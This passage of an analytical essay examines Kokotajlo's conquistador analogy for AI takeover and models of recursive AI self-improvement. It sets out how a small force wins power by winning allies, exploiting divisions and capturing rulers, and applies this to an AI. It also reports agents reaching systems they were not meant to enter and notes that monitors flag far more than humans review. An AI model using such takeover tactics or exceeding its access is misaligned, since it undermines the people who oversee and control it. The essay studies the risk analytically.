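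An expert would need weeks or months for the same search. If all 950 agents ran the whole time, they used about 20,000 hours in total, while an expert working full time for three months would use about 500. On those figures, the search was faster because there were so many agents, not because each one worked faster than a person. After the search, human scientists had to do the experiments at the usual speed. They have early signs that the system might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but they still don't know what it does. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the work.

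A scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputes how independent the discovery was. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says his team had been sharing its research with Claude and the new finding matches the team's work. If Claude did draw on that research, the 21 hours don't include all the time that went into the discovery. Either way, they cover only the time the agents spent searching a database.

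Comparing hundreds of theorems with one enzyme gives only weak evidence that waiting explains the difference. The results come from different companies with different models, and each company chose what to publish. OpenAI tried thousands of problems, while Anthropic's biology group had existed only since the spring. Besides involving no waiting, mathematics has many answers that a computer can check automatically, which makes it easier to train a model to produce correct ones. The enzyme result also isn't purely laboratory science, because Claude's part of the work was reading data that other people had collected. A fairer test would give one model a long list of questions from both fields, fixed in advance, and record how long it took before outsiders accepted each answer.

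## The conquistadors: real small groups that overthrew large states

An AI that relied on other people's laboratories and factories would wait less if it controlled them. Thinking fast doesn't give it control, and it would start with very little of the world's money, equipment or manpower. Yvain's remark about 530 Spaniards was a one-line reply to the doubt that an AI could take control from that position. Kokotajlo (2020) developed it into a full argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*.

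He was replying to a line of reasoning that he had heard from several people, including Grace and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. It goes roughly like this:

1. To take over the world, an actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined.
2. A new AI would start with very little power.
3. So it would have to grow much faster than everyone else for a while, for example through an intelligence explosion in one laboratory.
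4. But an intelligence explosion would probably be spread over many companies and countries.
5. So a takeover by a single AI is unlikely.

Kokotajlo disputed the first step. He argued that three small European forces in the early sixteenth century overcame opponents with vastly more people and wealth, although the Europeans' technology and skill were only somewhat better. So a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world, and an AI might do the same without miraculous technology or rapid self-improvement. He thought this could happen even in a slow takeoff, if one AI were somewhat better than the many others that people had under control.

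### Three conquests

| Leader | Force | Opponent | Time taken, according to Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | 1519–1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 men | The Inca Empire, which was much bigger | 1532–1572, though he held the emperor within months |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | Port states around the Indian Ocean and the empires behind them | 1506–1513 |

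Cortés sailed in defiance of the governor of Cuba. On his way to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, he fought some peoples and made allies of others. He entered the city as a guest and, by his own account, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. The governor sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés surprised it near the coast and recruited the survivors. Tenochtitlan then rose against the Spaniards, who fled by night in the summer of 1520 with heavy losses. Cortés came back the following May with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and the city fell in August. Kokotajlo puts the defenders at 80,000 to 300,000 men with 400 boats.

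Pizarro reached Peru just as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. He invited Atahualpa to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca, killed much of his largely unarmed retinue and captured him. Atahualpa's army was camped nearby and did not attack. The Spaniards gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then executed him in 1533. They took the capital, Cuzco, with local help and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who later rebelled and nearly retook the city. The last independent Inca ruler held out in the mountains until 1572.

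Afonso, a Portuguese commander, wanted instead to hold the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean, so that Portugal could shut out its competitors. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510, and Malacca, near modern Singapore, in 1511. He attacked Malacca with about 1,200 men. Portuguese accounts put its defenders at 20,000, which may be an exaggeration, but Malacca certainly had far more people than he did, and plenty of artillery.

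An important part of Afonso's plan failed in 1513, although Kokotajlo wrote that he had completed it by then. Afonso attacked Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, but his scaling ladders broke under the weight of his men. He never took the city, so merchants could still ship pepper up the Red Sea to Egypt and on to Europe. By the 1560s, they seem to have carried about as much that way as before the Portuguese arrived. He gained firm control of Hormuz, which controls the entrance to the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. His conquests were still remarkable for so small a force, but Portugal never achieved the monopoly they were meant to secure.

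### Technology and cunning

Kokotajlo offered two explanations for the conquests, and thought neither was enough alone. The Europeans had better technology, including ships, steel and, in the Americas, horses and gunpowder. They were also better at strategy and diplomacy. They knew which promises they could break, and how to talk their way out of trouble when fighting would not work. He thought this skill came from experience. Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands for a generation before Cortés landed in Mexico, and Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow. The Incas seem to have known nothing about what had happened to the Aztecs.

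To show that technology was not enough, he imagined Cortés handing all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. He doubted they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country much better than Cortés did. This is a guess about something that never happened, like Kruel's guess about the scientists in Rome. It also leaves out an advantage Cortés had as a stranger. A people who would never have followed their neighbours' warriors into battle might have followed his.

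The evidence for superior cunning is mixed. The historian Matthew Restall describes seizing rulers and looking for local allies as standard Spanish practice, which supports Kokotajlo's point about experience and suggests that Cortés did not need to be a genius. But the Spanish sometimes misjudged what the locals would tolerate. While Cortés was at the coast, the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, which provoked an uprising that nearly destroyed the Spanish.

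Historians also disagree about how large the technological gap was. John Guilmartin, who studied the war in Peru, argued that steel weapons, armour and horses gave the Spaniards an enormous advantage in open battle. Kokotajlo called the Aztecs and the Spanish "pretty similar" on paper, which is hard to defend when only one side had iron, horses and ocean-going ships. If he underestimated the gap, the conquests are weaker evidence that a modest lead is enough to overthrow a large state.

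He wrote that if he was wrong about cunning, his conclusion would be even stronger, because the conquistadors would have won with fewer advantages. But that follows only if nothing else, such as luck or an epidemic, replaces cunning in the explanation.

### How a small force grows

Kokotajlo later read several histories of the conquests, and in June 2020 he gave a short talk about them, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, which put much more weight on politics. He described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". As in his plan for the time travellers, the conqueror uses the people he wins over in one fight to help win the next, so he never has to face all his opponents at once. People join him partly because each expects others to join, and Kokotajlo called a leader who attracts followers in this way a Schelling point.

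He also argued against giving Spanish armour too much credit. When someone in the audience suggested that it had made the Spaniards almost invulnerable, he answered that many of them had swapped it for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many Spaniards died, and the expedition was nearly destroyed several times.

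In the discussion after the talk, Kokotajlo said that from a list of the conquistadors' assets he would have expected them to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, but they beat empires about 10,000 times their size. A reader replied that this ratio was the wrong measure, because if conquering one group helps you conquer the next, then above some threshold the final result depends mainly on how many people there are to conquer.

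The reply is easy to illustrate. Suppose that in each round of a campaign a force loses a share *l* of its fighters and recruits a share *r*. After *n* rounds, a force that began with N₀ fighters has:

Nₙ = N₀(1 − l + r)ⁿ

If a force of 500 men loses a fifth of its number in every round but recruits half its number, it grows to about 95,000 after twenty rounds. If it recruits only a tenth, it shrinks to about 60. A moderate advantage in winning allies therefore determines whether the force becomes an army or nearly disappears. The size of the empire hardly affects the result until there is nobody left to recruit.

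The formula leaves out sudden disaster. If every round also carried a 5 per cent chance of being wiped out, even the growing force would survive all twenty rounds only about 36 per cent of the time. Anyone who studied only the survivors would see a smooth rise to power and might attribute it to skill.

### Epidemic disease

The most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument was that smallpox, not Spanish skill or steel, defeated the Aztecs and the Incas. Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI forecasting, argued that Old World diseases had wrecked these societies and that immune people could have taken over with no other advantage. On this view, the cases are a warning about engineered pandemics and have little to do with technology or strategy. Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this and added the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He withdrew the caveat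 after reading what he called "three giant history books".

His best argument is that Cortés made much of his progress before smallpox arrived. One reader thought that disease had weakened the Aztecs before Cortés came, and recommended *1493*, Charles Mann's book about the consequences of Columbus's voyages. Kokotajlo read it and reported that it confirmed the usual account, in which smallpox came in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés. By then, Cortés had won over the Tlaxcalans, who were old enemies of the Aztecs, marched to Tenochtitlan, and apparently ruled through Moctezuma for months. The epidemic then killed his allies as well as his enemies.

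How much Moctezuma's captivity shows depends on whether Cortés really ruled during it. Nearly everything we know about it comes from Spaniards who had an interest in claiming that the empire had already submitted, because that made the later war look like the suppression of a revolt. Restall argued in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that the emperor stayed in charge for most of that time and that Cortés invented much of the story. If so, Cortés had gained some useful allies and a place to stay in the capital before smallpox arrived, but he had not conquered anything like an empire.

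The epidemic also gave Cortés political advantages that death counts don't measure. It killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out, about eighty days into his reign. It also killed one of Cortés's main supporters in Tlaxcala, but that death increased his influence there by giving him a say in the succession. In a letter to the king of Spain, Cortés reported that the Tlaxcalans asked him to confirm the dead lord's young son as successor, and that he did so.

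In the 1520s, before Pizarro's conquest of Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, seems to have killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. A war between Atahualpa and his brother followed. Kokotajlo replied that civil wars are common anyway, and that an invader could exploit one whatever its cause. That is true of invaders in general, but if Pizarro needed a civil war, his conquest is a precedent only for cases where the other side is already fighting itself.

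Kokotajlo also argued that even if disease removed 90 per cent of an empire's strength, a force facing an opponent 10,000 times its size would still face one 1,000 times its size, and its victory would be almost as surprising. Barnett answered that a society which has lost nine tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, and perhaps almost none, because its chain of command has collapsed and the survivors are sick, hungry and bereaved. Kokotajlo doubted that the early losses were anywhere near 90 per cent. He thought that about half was more likely, and pointed out that the Black Death had killed a comparable share of Europeans without small bands of foreigners taking over their kingdoms.

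The Black Death is a useful comparison because it shows that an epidemic on that scale need not destroy a state. But no group of immune strangers with unfamiliar weapons landed in Europe in 1348, so it doesn't show how a state would cope with an epidemic and an invasion at once.

Disease did not help Afonso win, because the people around the Indian Ocean had lived with smallpox for centuries. Kokotajlo relied heavily on this point, and it does show that a small European force could win without an epidemic. Barnett replied that Afonso took ports rather than civilisations. That difference matters because a fleet can concentrate all its men on one harbour, and a garrison that holds a harbour can get supplies by sea. Ruling millions of people inland is much harder, and the Portuguese never did it in India on a scale close to that of the Spanish in Mexico.

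### The allies' war

By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent of the army they fought in at the final siege of Tenochtitlan, and the two sides were roughly similar in size. Accounts of a few hundred men defeating millions therefore leave out nearly everyone who fought on the Spanish side.

Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) argues that the conquest was, in the words of a Publishers Weekly review, "in many respects a civil war between natives". Restall describes local leaders who shrewdly used the newcomers to pursue their own quarrels. He thinks Manco Inca would probably have wiped out the Spaniards in Cuzco when he besieged it in 1536 if they had not had Andean allies, whose numbers grew from under 1,000 to more than 4,000 as some of Manco's brothers changed sides.

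The Aztec Empire was especially vulnerable to this kind of war. *The Aztec Empire*, an undergraduate study by Gardiner based on a sixteenth-century account written largely by Nahua scholars, describes a loose system in which conquered cities kept their own governments and customs but sent tribute because they feared the Aztec army. The Aztecs therefore did not have to garrison every province, and the system worked well while nobody could challenge them. But the greatest danger was always that the subject cities would defect. Gardiner argues that Spanish weapons and disease broke the belief that Aztec power was unassailable, and that little else held the empire together.

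Tlaxcala, about 100 km east of the Aztec capital, had never been part of the empire. The Aztecs had tried to conquer it since the 1480s, and battles in 1503, 1506 and 1517 reportedly cost thousands of lives. Tlaxcala was too small to win on its own. According to Gardiner, it could threaten the Aztecs only if other cities deserted them. For Tlaxcala, Cortés was the ally it had lacked in a war that had begun a generation before he arrived.

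Cortés's survival depended on the Tlaxcalans' decisions more than once. They fought him in September 1519 and might have destroyed his force if they had kept fighting, but their leaders chose an alliance. After the flight from Tenochtitlan, he reached them with a few hundred wounded and exhausted men. Some of the Tlaxcalans wanted to join the Aztecs and finish him off, but the majority disagreed. Without Tlaxcalan support, there would have been no second campaign.

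This does not refute Kokotajlo, because he did not claim that 500 Spaniards beat the Aztecs by themselves. He called allies crucial in the original post, and in the talk he made winning them the centre of his model. But the allies make the case a narrower precedent, because Cortés found a large, organised and well-armed population that already wanted his enemy overthrown. An invader facing a united people would have had to create that division himself, and the Mexican case is not evidence that he could have.

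If the Tlaxcalans supplied so many of the fighters, why did the Spaniards end up in charge? Kokotajlo acknowledged this puzzle and suggested that cunning was part of the answer, but that other things mattered more. He later wondered whether disease had made it easier for the Spanish to betray their allies after the victory. Another likely reason is that more Spaniards kept arriving from overseas, while the Tlaxcalans had no comparable source of reinforcements.

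### Support from home

Kokotajlo described the conquests as cases of "non-state entities conquering states" more or less without help from home. He acknowledged that Spain and Portugal sent some reinforcements, and that Cortés and Pizarro may have been listened to only because they claimed to represent a great king.

The number of Spaniards at Tenochtitlan suggests that he understated the help. Cortés landed with about 500 men and lost several hundred in the retreat of 1520, but a year later he had about 1,000. Even if none of the first 500 had died, half of these men must have arrived after him. Many had come with the force sent to arrest him, and others on ships that brought horses and gunpowder. Nobody in Spain had planned to reinforce him, but he was operating on the edge of a society that kept producing ships, swords, horses and ambitious young men, and he could use whatever arrived.

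Pizarro also received reinforcements. His partner, Diego de Almagro, joined him in 1533 with about 150 more men, nearly doubling the force before it marched on Cuzco. During Manco's rebellion, the Incas destroyed four columns of Spaniards sent to relieve the city, a loss that most small groups could not have survived.

Afonso does not fit the description. He was the king's governor in India from 1509, and fleets sailed out from Lisbon every year. Kokotajlo used his case to rule out disease, but Afonso had the most state support of the three and did not try to take over an empire. Cortés and Pizarro did bring down empires with less official help, but disease was involved in both conquests. None of the three cases shows a small independent group overthrowing a large state without an epidemic.

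A better example is Robert Clive's victory at Plassey in 1757. Clive commanded about 3,000 troops for the East India Company, a private firm, against an army of perhaps 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had secretly agreed to put one of the ruler's generals, Mir Jafar, on the throne, and much of the opposing army did not fight. The Company soon controlled the revenues of one of the richest regions in the world. Disease played no part in this, but the Company had been trading in India for about 150 years, most of Clive's soldiers were Indian, and he had help from the Royal Navy.

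### When is a country conquered?

According to Kokotajlo, Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he arrived, and "Two years later, he ruled the place." Restall lists the belief that Spain controlled the Americas within a few years of arriving as one of his seven myths. The conquistadors encouraged this belief because the king rewarded people who could report a completed conquest.

In 1521 Cortés controlled the ruins of one city and had alliances with many others. For years the Spaniards collected tribute through local nobles, though few Spaniards could speak the nobles' language. Elsewhere they had no control. In 1525 Cortés visited Nojpeten, the island capital of the Itzá Maya in what is now Guatemala. The Spanish captured it 172 years later, in 1697, which supports Kruel's 2012 point about how long the rest of the region took to conquer. *Spanish men behaving badly in the land of the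 Itzá Maya*, in Times Higher Education, reviews Grant Jones's book about the campaign.

The Maya may have lasted so long because they were divided. An invader who captured the ruler of one state gained no authority over the next. The Aztec and Inca empires had rulers whom people were used to obeying, so the Spaniards could take over an existing system of tribute and labour. But quarrels between Maya kingdoms also gave the Spaniards allies in Guatemala, so division doesn't always protect people. A state seems to have been most vulnerable when its government was centralised and its subjects hated it.

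Kokotajlo has replied that the important date is when the conquered lose their last realistic chance to drive the invader out, not when the invader gains full control. He argued that this holds even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. His standard is sensible for anyone worried about AI, because a warning that comes after the last chance to act is useless, but it is hard to apply. By this test, Pizarro had not conquered Peru in 1533, because Manco nearly expelled the Spaniards three years later. In Mexico, the last chance may have passed when Tenochtitlan fell, or not until later epidemics had killed most of the population. The two-year figure depends on choosing the earliest plausible date.

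Even on that date, Cortés did not have a decisive advantage. He had overthrown the region's strongest state with the help of its rivals, and he could not have defeated those rivals in 1521 if they had united against him.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his cases. He began with only Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that other people in the same period must have done something similar, and found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching. He argued that three such successes from one small corner of Europe within a few decades could hardly be a coincidence, and that there had not been many failures.

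The prediction was a good idea, but it tested only whether another success existed. Kokotajlo would have found Afonso just as quickly if ninety per cent of such expeditions had ended in disaster. When someone at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He said he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world.

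Other expeditions also failed, and starvation was not the only cause. In 1517, two years before Cortés, Francisco Hernández de Córdoba took about 110 men to Yucatán. Maya warriors killed around half of them, and he died of his wounds. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, tried to conquer Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later, and Narváez was not among them.

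Hernando de Soto's failure in North America is especially hard to reconcile with the theory that experience was decisive. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, where he watched the capture of an emperor. In 1539 he landed in Florida with more than 600 men and over 200 horses, a larger force than Cortés or Pizarro had started with. He seized local chiefs as hostages, as he had learned to do in Peru. Soto died during the expedition, and after four years about half of its members were still alive and had conquered nothing.

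Chile is the clearest example of conquistadors failing in war. Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541 and pushed south into the lands of the Mapuche. Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had been Valdivia's groom, learned how the Spaniards used their horses, then escaped and taught his people how to fight them. In 1553 the Mapuche killed Valdivia and every Spaniard with him. They killed another governor in 1598, then destroyed or drove out all the Spanish towns south of the Biobío river. Spain recognised the river as a frontier in 1641, and the Mapuche kept their independence until the Chilean army defeated them in the 1880s. The Spaniards had steel, horses, local allies and reinforcements, but the Mapuche had time to learn how to fight them and had no emperor to capture.

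Afonso's record also looks less impressive with the failures included. Besides being defeated at Aden, he was badly wounded in a disastrous attack on Calicut in January 1510. He took Goa that March, lost it in May and retook it in November. Chinese fleets drove the Portuguese away from China's coast in 1521 and 1522.

Kokotajlo's partial answer is that the Americas had no other major empires to conquer. Narváez and Soto were looking for a second Mexico that did not exist. If we count only attacks on large centralised empires in the Americas, the Spaniards won two out of two. But two cases are very few, and this rule narrows the precedent to states with a ruler worth capturing and subjects willing to rebel. We also risk choosing the rule after seeing the results, since Aden and Calicut were wealthy and organised, and Afonso failed at both.

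A fair count would also have to include neglected successes. In 1537, Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada reached the highlands of Colombia with fewer than 200 men, what was left of a much larger expedition. Within about two years they had overcome the Muisca, a people numbering in the hundreds of thousands.

Such a count would need a list of attempts chosen without regard to how they ended. The Spanish crown issued written contracts to people who wanted to conquer new territory, so a researcher could start by tracing the outcome of every contract. That list would still miss some attempts, including Cortés's, because he had no licence to conquer Mexico. The researcher would also have to decide in advance what counts as success, and after how many years. Pizarro's invasion of Peru would count as a success after one year but very nearly as a failure after four. The Montejo family invaded Yucatán three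 times between 1527 and the 1540s and gained control of part of it on the third attempt, which could count as one success out of one or one out of three. For each attempt, the researcher would need to record the size of both sides, the allies, the reinforcements and any epidemic to be able to tell which of these made the difference.

Kokotajlo has not made this count, and no historian seems to have published one. The closest figure in the discussion of his talk is one he recalled reading somewhere, that India had been conquered in 19 out of 21 attempts, "Or something like that." But most of those invaders would have had large armies.

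The successes still weaken the reasoning Kokotajlo set out to oppose, which was that a weak actor could win only by growing faster than everyone else through its own efforts. Cortés, Pizarro and Clive instead gained most of their power by recruiting people who already had it. Their successes show that a small force can overthrow a much larger power when its opponents are divided, and would show this even if a hundred other expeditions had failed.

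## Where a self-improving AI differs from a transported group

Cortés could double his force only because ships kept arriving with more Spaniards. A company can double its AI workforce by running more copies of the same program, if it can get the chips. An AI also differs from a transported group in several other ways, some of which make its position worse.

| | Transported group | Self-improving AI | Effect on the AI's prospects |
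|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Brings answers that other people have already tested | Has to find out things nobody knows | Worse |
| Tools | Leaves its tools behind | Starts among modern factories and networks | Better |
| Numbers | Has to recruit or raise new members | Can run as many copies as the hardware allows | Better |
| Survival | Needs food, which it can find almost anywhere | Needs chips and power, which people control | Worse |
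| Rivals | Meets nobody with similar knowledge | Meets other developers' AIs | Worse |
| Helpers | Has to win over strangers | Already works with large numbers of people | Probably better |
| Growth | Has a lead that shrinks as locals copy it | May have a lead that widens | Much better, if it happens |

The rows differ greatly in importance, so counting them is pointless. Some also matter for only one of the conclusions people draw. For example, rivals make it harder for a single AI to overpower everyone else, but competition between developers probably makes AI improve faster.

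### Knowledge, tools and numbers

Nobody can tell an AI what its successor should look like, so it has to try ideas, most of which will fail, whereas a time traveller already knows which inventions work. This need for trial and error is one of the better reasons to doubt fast self-improvement. Kruel's Roman comparison obscures it because his hundred scientists start with two thousand years of finished research.

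AI systems have become good at repeating what others have done, which is the time traveller's task. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

There is less evidence about whether AI models can choose what to try next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is useful, but making sound decisions is a much smaller achievement than having an idea as important as algebraic notation.

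*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest goes much faster for a while and then depends on people with ladders again. So we could not tell from a burst of quick progress by AI agents whether they can also make the harder improvements.

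The AI has better tools than the transported group, since it can ask someone to order a precisely made part. Several times in 2026, AI agents also reached external computer systems that their developers had not meant them to enter. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports this of agents at OpenAI. Rome had no comparable systems for a newcomer to reach.

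A self-improving AI has the advantage that it can be copied. A blacksmith in Rome would need years to train an apprentice, but a copy of an AI starts with everything the original knows. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They are less useful than 30,000 different people would be, because copies tend to share blind spots and look in the same places. If their output grew only with the square root of their number, they would achieve as much as about 173 agents whose work never overlapped.

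### Hardware, rivals and helpers

If the Romans turned against the hundred scientists, some of the scientists could flee to the countryside and live on bread and olives. An AI can't do that because it runs in large data centres that use a lot of electricity, and people can find those data centres, refuse to supply them or stop anyone from building more. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An AI could spread to computers elsewhere, but it would still need chips and power stations that belong to someone.

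People can use this control only if they notice that something is wrong. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every agent's actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. According to Raj, the company's systems also flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, but humans see only about 50 of them. People still have control, but they depend heavily on software to detect when they need to use it.

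An AI that tried to seize power would face other AIs of similar ability, run by companies and governments with good reasons to stop it. Neither the time travellers nor Cortés had rivals of this kind. A Roman general, for example, could not have hired a hundred modern scientists of his own. Such rivals make a decisive advantage much harder to get, but they also make it harder for any one developer to slow down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads.

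An AI would also find it easier than the scientists did to get human help, because it speaks its hosts' languages and many of them already ask it for advice and pay for its work. But most of these people only want a task done, whereas the Tlaxcalans fought beside Cortés because they wanted the Aztecs overthrown. An AI could exploit quarrels more easily than this difference suggests, because companies and governments that fear each other have a reason to give their own systems more responsibility. Those companies and governments would expect to remain in charge, as the Tlaxcalans probably did.

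### A lead that can grow

The biggest difference is that a self-improving AI can increase its own abilities, while a transported group arrives with a fixed stock of knowledge. That knowledge loses value whenever a local learns part of it, as Slater's did once other American mills opened. Kruel's scientists could do new research in Rome, but with worse instruments than they had at home, so they would probably discover less than if they had stayed.

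An AI that improves itself might get further ahead as time goes on. Whether it would depends largely on how much harder the next improvement is to find than the last one. Researchers often summarise this in a single number, the returns parameter *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles each time the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. If S is software quality and R is cumulative research, both starting at 1, then:

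S = R^r

To double S, someone has to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that software quality means how much work those chips can do. Twice the quality then gives twice as much research a month. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the AI gets through research twice as fast, so each doubling takes this many times as long as the last:

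2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is above 1, this is less than 1 and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the research and getting better at it. Here are the times in months, if the first doubling takes a year:

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 84 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
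| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | about 26 |

So the explosion that Good predicted doesn't follow if each improvement is enough harder to find than the last.

At *r* = 2 each doubling is shorter than the last, and in the model infinitely many of them occur within the first 41 months. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), probably no one in the field expects this to happen literally. Something would stop the process first, and the model is useful only if it describes a large part of the rise before that point.

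The same paper also points out that this kind of model describes software becoming more efficient, not more intelligent. Getting more work out of the same chips amounts to hiring more researchers of the same ability, and a million competent researchers might still miss what one much better researcher would see. Since an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, the paper treats the model as something like a lower bound.

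### What the simple model leaves out

The model's most important omission is the limit on computing power. It treats research as thinking alone, but AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest went to experiments. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the number of chips stays fixed, each researcher has half as much computing power for experiments, and thinking faster wouldn't shorten the wait for chips.

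Better software makes each experiment cheaper, which helps. It may not help enough, because some improvements work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T like this:

C = T × min(A, T)

If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until someone gets more chips. Nobody knows how close the real world is to this. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

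The value of *r* could also fall as research proceeds. Suppose that training a model has two parts, each using half the computing power, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. If it makes that part ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, because the other part still needs as much computing power as before. There is also a limit to how much some parts can improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls because of the parts AI can't yet improve.

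The process also depends on people. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes so much of Anthropic's code that human review has become the bottleneck. Writing code faster doesn't shorten the review, just as driving faster doesn't shorten the hour of shopping.

Each round also takes a minimum amount of time. At *r* = 2, the sixth doubling would take about two months, which may be less than a company needs to train and test a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite at any finite date unless the generation time approaches zero. If a generation always takes three months, there are only four a year, and quality stays finite however much each generation improves on the last.

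This is less reassuring than it may sound, because growth can be extremely fast without ever becoming infinite. One of the paper's examples is:

dA/dt = A log A, which gives A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

Here A eventually overtakes any exponential curve, though it always stays finite. If A started at 2 and the time unit were a year, it would reach about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and over a million after three.

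Some omissions work in the opposite direction. A more capable AI earns its developer more money, which pays for more chips and data, so computing power would not stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model but expect it to be slower than the software loop, because buildings and power stations take years to construct.

### Is AI research already accelerating?

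Published evidence doesn't settle whether *r* is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They take efficiency to have tripled each year, and use the same figure for researchers and computing power, which gives:

r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

At that value, progress would neither accelerate nor slow down, but the result is so exact only because the two numbers behind it are round. Their paper lists other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole development process. With inputs still tripling, these would put *r* anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1. Three doublings would take about 15 years at the low end and about 26 months at the high end. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 model of a software-driven explosion used an even wider range,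 from 0.4 to 3.6.

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to cover partial automation. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

r × a × b > 1

The term *b* measures how much better software raises an AI's capabilities, and *a* measures how much more capable AI raises research effort. Capabilities are measured with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *b* is estimated at 6.5, so doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points to the index. With *r* at 1, *a* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

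Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close we are to the threshold by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had said in a survey that its AI made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is too high. They also think the value of each point has been rising, so an average over the whole period may understate its current value.

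The survey figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess, with low confidence, of about 1.55 for the speed-up in the company's research work. Using 1.55 instead of 4 lowers the value of each point to less than 3 per cent. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, started from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before. He argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies a more than twofold gain from coding agents alone. But programmers who can produce code with almost no effort may merge a lot of code that has little value.

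In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham called their calibration "very loose". They did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures AI's share of the company's AI research and development. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at this level for 26 per cent of the research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, where AI does large pieces of work under close direction, but none was at AL5.

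The rise is striking, but Claude itself did the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how each kind of task was done, and had a separate copy of Claude assign the levels. The index also measures AI's share of the work, not the speed of progress. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The work at AL3 presumably speeds up as well, but the index doesn't show by how much.

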